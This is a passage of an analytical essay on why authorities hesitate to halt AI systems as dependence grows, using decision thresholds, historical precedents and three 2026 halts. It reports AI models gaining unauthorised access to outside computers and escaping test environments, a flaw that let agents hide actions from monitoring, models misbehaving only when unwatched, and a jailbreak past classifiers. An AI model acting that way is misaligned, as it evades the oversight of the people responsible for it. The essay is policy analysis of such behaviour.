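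Waiting adds risk even if halting would be no more damaging later. Gan calculates that a 1 percent monthly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 11 percent over a year.

Dependence makes waiting worse because halting does more harm as dependence grows. In the second example, suppose the holder thinks the danger is 15 percent likely when dependence is 30, 30 percent likely when it is 50, and 70 percent likely when it is 100. The thresholds for halting at those points are 18, 36 and 83 percent. The estimated probability more than quadruples but stays below the threshold at every stage, which illustrates Collingridge's dilemma.

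A holder who waits for evidence wrongly assumes that a halt will still be worth ordering when it arrives. A holder who foresaw this problem would calculate differently at the start. When dependence is 30, a halt costs 45 and the expected harm of leaving the system running at that level is 37.5, so the formula favours not halting. But if the holder will never halt later either, the relevant harm is the 600 at stake once dependence reaches 100, and 15 percent of that is 90. By this calculation the holder should halt immediately, unless the benefits of using the system in the meantime, which the calculation omits, are worth more than the difference.

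### False alarms

A low threshold means that most halts will turn out to have been unnecessary. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates this with Aesop's fable. Answering an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour, while a wolf would take perhaps three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore raise the alarm whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10 percent likely. If he does, as many as nine alarms in ten may be false, and the villagers will stop coming.

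Roulston and Smith then assume that people obey warnings less often when more of them are false. In the simplest version of their model, this assumption raises the best probability threshold for advising a cheap precaution from almost nothing to about 58 percent. At the time, the UK Met Office issued its early warnings of severe weather at 60 percent.

A legal order to stop a system is harder to ignore than a weather warning. But a regulator still needs people to cooperate, as the searches for virtual private networks during Italy's ChatGPT ban suggest, and a minister whose first halt looked pointless will struggle to win support for a second. Even a careful decision-maker may therefore hold off when the formula favours a halt, to save their credibility for a clearer case.

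Raising the threshold for issuing warnings does not always help much. When Roulston and Smith applied their model to rare events and to people with little patience for false alarms, a higher threshold cut the expected loss by less than 5 percent, because forecasters were hardly ever confident enough to issue the warnings that people would obey. Officials who save their credibility for a near-certain AI danger may likewise never get to use it.

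How many false alarms to accept also depends on which losses the holder most wants to avoid. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes one day in thirty and does ten times as much damage as the precaution costs. With the same forecasts, someone trying to keep their average loss low would take precautions on 8 percent of harmless days, while someone trying to avoid a ruinous month would do so on 23 percent. But both weather models rely on many repeated forecasts. A minister may face the decision to halt a major AI system once in a career, and will have no run of quiet months to offset the loss from a wrong decision.

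Opinion about false alarms can also change suddenly after a death, even when the danger is the same as before. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority did not publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's transit authority reminded riders about the buttons after the man caught in the escalator in February 2026 had died. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

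### Rivals who would not halt

A decision-maker loses more by halting when a rival keeps its systems running, and the halt may also do less good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which the competitors' research creates a shared danger of disaster. Suppose two states run similar systems, and either system could cause a disaster that would hit both. If only one state halts, it removes about half the danger, so *e* is 0.5 and the threshold doubles.

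At a dependence of 50 in the first example, each state would halt alone only if it thought the danger more than 57 percent likely, while a joint halt would be worthwhile above 29 percent. If both put the danger at 40 percent, a state that halted alone would lose 100 and avoid an expected loss of 70, so neither halts. If they halted together, each would lose 100 and avoid an expected loss of 140. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

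The rivalry matters only between those two thresholds. Below 29 percent, even a joint halt would not be worthwhile, and above 57 percent each state would halt whatever the other did. So competing governments could stop out of self-interest, as the subtitle of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests. That paper models two states that each choose to race or pause in developing superintelligence. It adds that the leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

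Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. The leader might therefore lose fairly little by halting for eleven months but lose its lead by halting for fourteen. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory must work only on safety for at least 17 months to bring the monthly danger under a fixed ceiling, so the leader could not finish that work before the rival caught up. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, and Gan's model leaves out how the rival would respond.

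### The holder's private incentives

So far the holder has weighed everyone's losses equally. Real holders also have careers, budgets and reputations, which a halt can harm more easily than help. If an official switches off a system that hospitals use, the disruption is on the news that evening and the public knows who ordered the halt. But the official can't prove that the halt prevented a disaster, even if it did.

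An official who gives the cost of a halt three times as much weight as the harm it might prevent has a threshold three times the one in the formula. In the first example, where the threshold never passed 40 percent, this official would order no halt once dependence exceeded 100. Private incentives can therefore rule out a halt even when the cost of halting does not outgrow the harm at stake.

Companies also have reasons not to halt their own systems. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed framework for AI developers, warns that a full shutdown may break customers' applications and drive them to competitors. The company would bear those losses, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Microsoft still withdrew its chatbot Tay for toxic output, and Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica because it made things up, but both were new and hardly anybody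 depended on them.

Regulators have weighed these considerations before and left a dangerous machine running. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the steel lids of some reactors. One of the suspect plants was Davis-Besse in Ohio. According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, its owner, FirstEnergy, told the NRC that shutting down before planned maintenance could be costly and cause power shortages. The NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. On 7 March the company found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, describes this as the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

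The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had "strong justification" to order an earlier shutdown, and blamed the delay of about six weeks largely on concern about the company's finances. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised the report, according to ENR, a construction industry magazine. But NRC (2003) confirmed that staff had considered the financial impact of an unscheduled shutdown, and defended this as part of the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulates.

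The evidence had also been ambiguous. An NRC official told the public broadcaster Ideastream in *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that staff had unanimously seen no safety problem in letting the plant run until February, but would have shut it immediately if they had known about the hole. Staff had a clear account of what a shutdown would cost from the company that would lose the money, but were unsure how likely the danger was.

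Davis-Besse also shows that regulators can be criticised for failing to act. There was no accident, yet the inspector general and Congress's auditors both faulted the NRC, because anyone could see the hole. The risk of such criticism should make regulators more willing to order a halt, but it may have less effect with AI. Perez passes on a warning that more capable systems may misbehave only where they expect nobody to catch them, so fewer incidents could mean that the danger has become harder to see. An official who left such a system running might never face evidence of the mistake.

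### Whether a large enough catastrophe justifies any halt

If an AI system could cause human extinction, *H* is so large that almost any probability seems to justify a halt. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar result. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk that looks almost negligible, especially if the planner is patient and AI makes the economy grow quickly. In the second example, raising the harm at stake to 1,000,000 would cut the threshold at a dependence of 200 from 182 percent to 0.2 percent.

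But this holds only if the decision-maker believes the estimate. Suppose advisers tell a minister there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe of that size. The expected harm is 10,000, far more than the halting cost of 2,000. If the minister thinks the advisers' reasoning has only a 1 percent chance of being sound, and that there is no danger if it is unsound, the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.01 percent. The expected harm is then 100, and the minister leaves the system on.

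The minister would have some reason to be sceptical, because *Revisiting the shutdown problem* finds gaps in the case for extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe several routes to catastrophe but decline to estimate the probability of extinction. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project that puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI at 75 percent if development continues at full speed. Given one source with no figure and another with 75 percent, a minister will probably be guided by whichever advisers they trust.

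The holder of a shutdown power also can't halt a system every time somebody describes a big enough catastrophe, because then anyone with a frightening story could get any system switched off. People who want to keep the system running can likewise claim that a halt would destroy civilisation. When both choices are said to risk enormous harm, the decision again depends on how likely each harm is.

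### Whether officials calculate at all

The opposite objection is that officials don't multiply probabilities by harms. Some evidence from aviation supports this. The rules require pilots to break off an unstable landing approach and try again, but Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study in which they did so only about 3 percent of the time. Breaking off takes a few minutes and some extra fuel. The pilots' behavior is hard to explain with the formula, unless years of landing safely after unstable approaches have convinced them that the danger is tiny.

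The NRC seems to have relied partly on a checklist. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the Davis-Besse decision, told Ideastream that the agency had five criteria for shutting the plant down. Roulston and Smith distinguish models of how people should decide from models of how they do decide, and the threshold formula is the first kind.

This makes the formula a poor guide to any single decision. A minister may order a halt that does far too much damage because voters are angry, or fail to order a far less damaging one because nobody wants to sign it. But the argument about dependence assumes only that officials hesitate more when a halt would do more damage, and the NRC's staff did weigh the damage, whether or not they put numbers on it. If officials ignored the damage, they would halt systems that many people depend on as readily as systems that few do.

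## Three halts of 2026

Governments and companies ordered at least three large halts of AI systems in 2026. In February the Pentagon told its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and in October it announced that its own use had ended. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their own training and testing after their models got into other organisations' computers.

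Any one of these halts disproves the claim that nobody will ever order one. Step 5 of the argument concerns only heavy dependence, so judging whether the halts also count against it requires knowing how much other work relied on each system and how long the system took to stop.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

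On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, effective immediately. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

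The halt therefore went much further than the order required. The directive did not bar an American programmer in Chicago from using Fable 5, but she lost access anyway because Anthropic could not distinguish her from a colleague in Toronto.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. A way around a model's safeguards is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one abroad, but the criminal in Ohio would have kept full access if Anthropic had been able to separate the users the directive covered from the rest. Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known case in which the US government used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The Commerce Department had the legal authority to act, unlike many of those who might have stopped the incidents in Perez's study, but that authority came from a law meant for a different problem.

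#### The dispute over the grounds

A US official confirmed that the directive existed, but the fullest account of the reasons for it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing them down. Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said on 12 June that the problem was narrow and that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

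Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a precaution.

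If this is right, the halt prevented very little, because anyone who wanted those vulnerabilities could have found them with models that stayed on sale. That would make *e*, as defined in the previous section, close to zero.

A defender of the order could reply that nobody knew this on 12 June. Anthropic had just released a model that it described as exceptionally good at hacking, and outsiders already had a way past some of its safeguards. Officials could not tell from one report whether similar prompts would get past the rest. Anthropic itself ran the later tests that made the jailbreak look harmless. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's account of their conclusions.

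Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

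#### Why this halt cost so little

Customers had had three days to build on Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for software that adopts the newest model automatically, because a firm could have come to rely on Fable 5 without anybody there deciding to. It also warned that moving work to another model might require new checks on data handling, validation and promises to customers.

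The partners using Mythos 5 lost more, because nothing else they had was as good at finding security flaws in their own systems. But they had managed without it until 9 June.

Because a halt would do little damage, the threshold probability for ordering one was low, and the Commerce Department could reasonably act on weak evidence. If the same report had concerned a model that companies had been building on for a year, the department would have needed much better evidence. Officials could act before anyone depended on Fable 5 only because the report reached them in the model's first week.

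### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude turned large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence and had no connection to weapons.

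The Pentagon's best-known use of Claude was in the Maven Smart System, its main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. Analysts use Maven to review satellite images, drone footage and other material. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays a BBC investigation, Maven passed this material to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

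#### Dependence as a reason to halt

The Pentagon got rid of Claude partly because it had come to depend on it. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's research and technology, saw a threat. He later recalled wondering what would happen if the software went down or refused to work in the next fight. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him saying that the leadership then realised it was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

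The more officials depend on a system that someone else can restrict, the more reason they have to replace it. The six steps leave this out and include dependence only as a reason to keep a system running. Officials still have to keep working while they replace the system, which is why the Pentagon phased Claude out over months.

Anthropic's contract did not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, says he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

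The next day President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would bar contractors from using its products in military work. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, and the military reportedly used Claude to support its operations there. Neither side wanted a sudden stop, and in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Amodei says the two sides had discussed a "smooth transition" and that he did not want to deprive soldiers of important tools during major combat operations.

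#### From the order to the end of use

Hegseth made the formal finding on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, or by early September.

On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The Marine Corps seems to have found the change easier. On 20 March, a Marine colonel said his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing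 to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The department missed the deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October a spokesperson told MeriTalk, "The Department of War has ceased the use of Anthropic products," using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The confirmation came a little over seven months after Trump's order and about five weeks after the deadline.

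Accounts conflict on when Maven moved off Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But former national security officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon told the BBC that Claude was part of Maven and that, as late as the last week of September, the department was using it for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. According to La Nación's *Es oficial*, which also relays the BBC's investigation, the Pentagon announced the end of its use in response to the BBC's question about these claims.

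Both accounts may be partly right. Michael had said that a tenth of the work remained, so some use in late September would contradict him only if it ran through Maven, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether it did. Maven also sent its data to several models, so Palantir could have moved the main workflows while some users still had access to Claude. Neither side is neutral. Michael led the talks with Anthropic and wanted to show that the department could do without it, while several of the BBC's sources spoke anonymously and some no longer worked for the government.

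The removal may still be incomplete. In November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, and he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", which leaves room for uses outside combat and procurement. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the exchange and adds that in May he called Mythos, the line of Anthropic models with the strongest hacking ability, "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

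#### What took the time

Replacing the model itself was quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another on classified networks was simple. Within hours of the government blacklisting Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on those networks.

The software around the model took much longer to replace. According to a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows were made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers across the department also stood to lose agents they had made for sifting large amounts of data. Kim's study of retired models found the same pattern in ordinary software.

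Each replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". The department finished in about seven months, so either Saunders was too pessimistic or officials shortened the process. If they shortened it, they removed Claude sooner by accepting some risk from less thoroughly checked software.

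A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Another official said that staff thought the change wasteful but were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. Some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

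This reluctance was partly about quality. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the difference on the department's own AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect it to their email, so the comparison does not show how good the replacement models were.

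Changing models also created a temporary danger. Staff had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones.

It is hard to say how much of the seven months was technically necessary. People who disliked the order had reason to exaggerate the difficulty, and the six-month allowance let everyone work slowly. In an emergency, officials could have waived certification and staff would probably have cooperated more, but they would have been trying to replace Claude during a war.

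#### A contract dispute, not an emergency

The government ordered Claude's removal because it feared Anthropic's restrictions would make the model stop at the wrong moment, not because Claude had done something dangerous. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

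Others doubt that this fear was the real reason. In August Judge Rita Lin, ruling on a separate designation under another law, found that the government had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic and had violated the First Amendment. Before the break, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cited a source who said senior defence officials had embraced the chance of a public fight. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they complained that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal finding, and supplied the reasons afterwards.

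On either view, the case does not test whether officials would quickly halt a dangerous system. The department called Claude a risk to national security and then relied on it for months in a war, which would be strange if officials had thought a failure was imminent. They may have judged that removing Claude overnight was more dangerous than keeping it, or never believed the risk was urgent.

The phase-out also limited the disruption from the halt, because Claude kept doing most of the work while staff built replacements. If the Pentagon had disconnected Claude on 27 February, it would have lost that work from the first day of the war until replacements were ready. The case is therefore good evidence of how long it takes to replace a deeply integrated system, but much weaker evidence that anyone would have ordered the halt without a six-month phase-out.

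### The laboratories' own pauses

OpenAI's pauses followed the July incident in which its agents compromised Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

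For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Another reason for the hold was that early tests suggested a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls critical.

Anthropic paused on a smaller scale. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests, because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly open to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company then suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability and briefly suspended its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and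 settings in which models train) for several weeks.

On 20 September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting training.

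#### Whether the pauses have ended

Most of the halts have ended. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* dates the restart of a large reinforcement learning run to 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did have critical hacking ability. OpenAI went ahead because it thought its new safeguards were good enough, not because the danger had turned out to be imaginary.

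The September pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. It also reports that on 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

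Anthropic had restarted its own and outside tests by 31 August, along with most of its reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the same. Some high-risk training environments were still closed because staff had to review them by hand, and others because they needed an improved classifier. Anthropic gave no date for reopening them.

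#### Who paid for them

The companies shielded their customers from the pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer-facing products continued, and Anthropic's new testing rules did not apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards. OpenAI cites "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's new monitoring will keep costing money, because it uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it watches.

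Both companies stopped without being forced by an outsider, so these halts were not strictly uses of an override power. They still show that a developer will stop its own work after a bad enough incident, at least when the work can wait. A paused training run can resume from the last saved version of the model.

Rivalry did not prevent the pauses, but it may have kept them short. In its August post, Anthropic distinguished one company's safety decisions from slowing the whole field, which it thought would need verifiable coordination between companies and governments.

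Anthropic's post also describes a small-scale case in which people could have stopped something and did not. By the spring the company was producing training environments faster than its staff could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent for faults such as tasks that rewarded cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Removing an environment would have harmed almost no one outside the company, so dependence does not explain the reviewers' decisions. They were probably overworked and receiving too many warnings.

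### Comparing the three

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | The laboratories' pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Three days after release | More than a year on classified networks | Mostly models not yet released |
| Integration | Little time for anyone to build on them | Maven, contractors' software, staff workflows | Internal research and testing |
| Substitute | Opus 4.8 and rival models at once | Rival models after rebuilding and security approval | None needed, since the work could wait |
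| Who bore the cost | Users and Anthropic | Pentagon staff, contractors and Anthropic | Mainly the companies that paused |
| Time from order to stop | Same day | About seven months | At once for OpenAI's riskiest runs |
| Length | 19 days | Still in force in November, perhaps with exceptions | 11 days to several weeks, longer for some work |

The halts were quickest where the least other work relied on the system, as expected from step 3 of the argument. But three cases are too few to establish this, and the people who gave the orders also chose how fast they should take effect. The Commerce Department wanted an immediate stop and got one. The Pentagon allowed six months, so its halt would have been slower than Anthropic's even if Claude had been as easy to replace as Fable 5.

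The agencies with the power to order a halt also differed in how much a halt would hurt them. The Commerce Department lost almost nothing when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. The Pentagon would have suffered directly from a sudden loss of Claude, and it had six months to prepare. Anthropic says the supply chain label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than its military contract, which was worth at most $200 million, but that loss did not fall on the officials who imposed the label. If this pattern is general, it is easier to get a regulator to stop a system that other people use than to get an army, a bank or a hospital to stop a system it uses itself.

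If Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic argued in defence of Fable 5, then the danger that worried the Commerce Department was already present in a much more widely used model that the directive did not cover. Officials may have come to agree that the ability was harmless, or they may never have considered Opus 4.8, since the report that alarmed them was about Fable 5. They may also have been unwilling to take away a model that so many customers had built on, as one would expect if dependence makes shutdown powers harder to use. Neither side has published anything that shows which explanation is true.

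None of these holders abruptly stopped a system that much else relied on. The Pentagon came closest, but it kept Claude running while it prepared a replacement. In March some of its staff were already doing by hand what Claude had done for them, and an order to stop immediately would have forced many more to do the same while the country was at war.

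## Whether an unused shutdown power still protects anyone

A shutdown power can go unused and still be a safeguard, contrary to step 6 of the argument. A regulator may never halt an AI system because none becomes dangerous enough, or because companies take more care when they know the regulator could halt their systems. In either case people are as safe as if the regulator had used the power. They are exposed only if the regulator sees a danger and doesn't act because a halt would be too disruptive.

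These situations look the same from outside because each produces years without a halt. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a test of danger set in advance, so that officials could not redefine an emergency afterwards. If no system ever met the test, nobody needed the power. If one did, the holder's minutes and memos should show whether officials considered a halt and why they did not order one. If the power deterred suppliers, they might spend more on testing once it existed, or more than similar companies beyond its reach. Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks quickly is evidence of this kind, but it came after the Fable 5 halt, when the government had already used its power.

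The power to shut down an AI system can deter its supplier even if the power is unlikely to be used. Suppose a supplier would lose 1,000 from a shutdown and could remove the fault that might provoke one by spending 20 on testing. Testing is worthwhile if the supplier thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 2 percent, so even a regulator who would give the order one time in ten gets the fault fixed. But a supplier that is certain hospitals cannot manage without its system will put the chance at zero. The threat then stops working at about the same level of dependence at which the power becomes unusable, unless the supplier cannot predict what the regulator will do. For that reason, a minister known to act in anger may deter suppliers better than one who always weighs the consequences.

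### A promise that is sensible to make and not to keep

Threats can fail even when the people making them are competent and honest. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best policy to carry out once people have acted on their expectations, a problem economists call time inconsistency. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a river that seldom floods. A government may say that it will never bail out flood victims, but after a flood, helping them is the better choice. People know this from what governments have done before, so they ignore the warning, and some will presumably build by the river.

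Suppose a regulator sincerely intends to halt any medical or banking AI system that fails a certain safety test, and announces this. The announcement is useful because hospitals and banks that take it seriously will keep some staff in practice at working without the system and pay for a second supplier. Those that doubt the regulator won't spend the money.

In the second invented example from the section on when a decision-maker would halt, the halting cost is 0.05*D*², where *D* is dependence. Suppose dependence settles at 30 if the hospitals and banks believe the regulator and at 200 if they don't. Five years later the system fails the test, and the regulator thinks it is 50 percent likely to be dangerous. At a dependence of 30, the halting cost is 45 and the expected harm is 125, so the regulator halts the system. At 200, the halting cost is 2,000 and the expected harm is 550, so the regulator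 leaves it running. The regulator therefore halts the system only if the hospitals and banks believed it would.

If other hospitals have stopped maintaining their fallbacks, a hospital that keeps its own has almost no effect on the regulator's decision whether to order a shutdown, so it has paid to prepare for an order that will not come.

In the first example, where the halting cost is 2*D*, the regulator keeps the promise. At a dependence of 200, the halting cost is 400, less than the expected harm of 550, so hospitals that ignored the warning were mistaken. Time inconsistency therefore arises only if the halting cost outgrows the harm, as step 5 assumes, or if an official's private incentives exaggerate that cost. Time inconsistency explains how dependence could get so high, because users who expect the regulator to give in have no reason to limit their dependence.

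The regulator's promise to shut down a dangerous system should also be somewhat easier to keep than the government's promise not to bail out flood victims. Breaking the regulator's promise means accepting the danger, whereas a bailout costs money.

### Credit Suisse: a plan ready to sign

Powers over failing banks are the closest precedent for a shutdown power. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses bank regulation as one of its main examples. After the Swiss government bailed out UBS in 2008 and other governments rescued their own banks, regulators tried to make such rescues unnecessary. They acquired powers of *resolution*, which let them take control of a failing bank, keep its vital services going, and make its shareholders and certain creditors bear the losses. The main tool for the largest banks is the *bail-in*, which turns bonds into shares and so gives the bank new capital without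 public money.

Credit Suisse was the first global bank to come within a day of this treatment. Its customers had lost confidence after years of scandals and losses, and withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs after rumours spread in October 2022. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, started drafting a restructuring order that month. A second run began on 15 March 2023, the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States.

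*2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reports that FINMA had valued Credit Suisse twice for a bail-in and circulated near-final documents to foreign authorities on Saturday 18 March. FINMA had also asked the banker Sergio Ermotti whether he would run the bank. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders and converted all the bail-in bonds. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and the central bank would have lent it up to 100 billion francs.

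On Sunday UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs in UBS shares. The government offered to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. It also used an emergency decree to bypass votes by both banks' shareholders.

FINMA (2023) explained that the authorities thought the takeover would stabilise the situation fastest and with less risk. The central bank and the finance ministry feared that a bail-in so soon after the American bank failures could set off a financial crisis. FINMA also doubted that customers would quickly regain trust in Credit Suisse, however much capital it had. A bail-in also carried a legal risk, because American investors held many of the bonds and the US securities regulator does not confirm in advance that a conversion is exempt from its registration rules.

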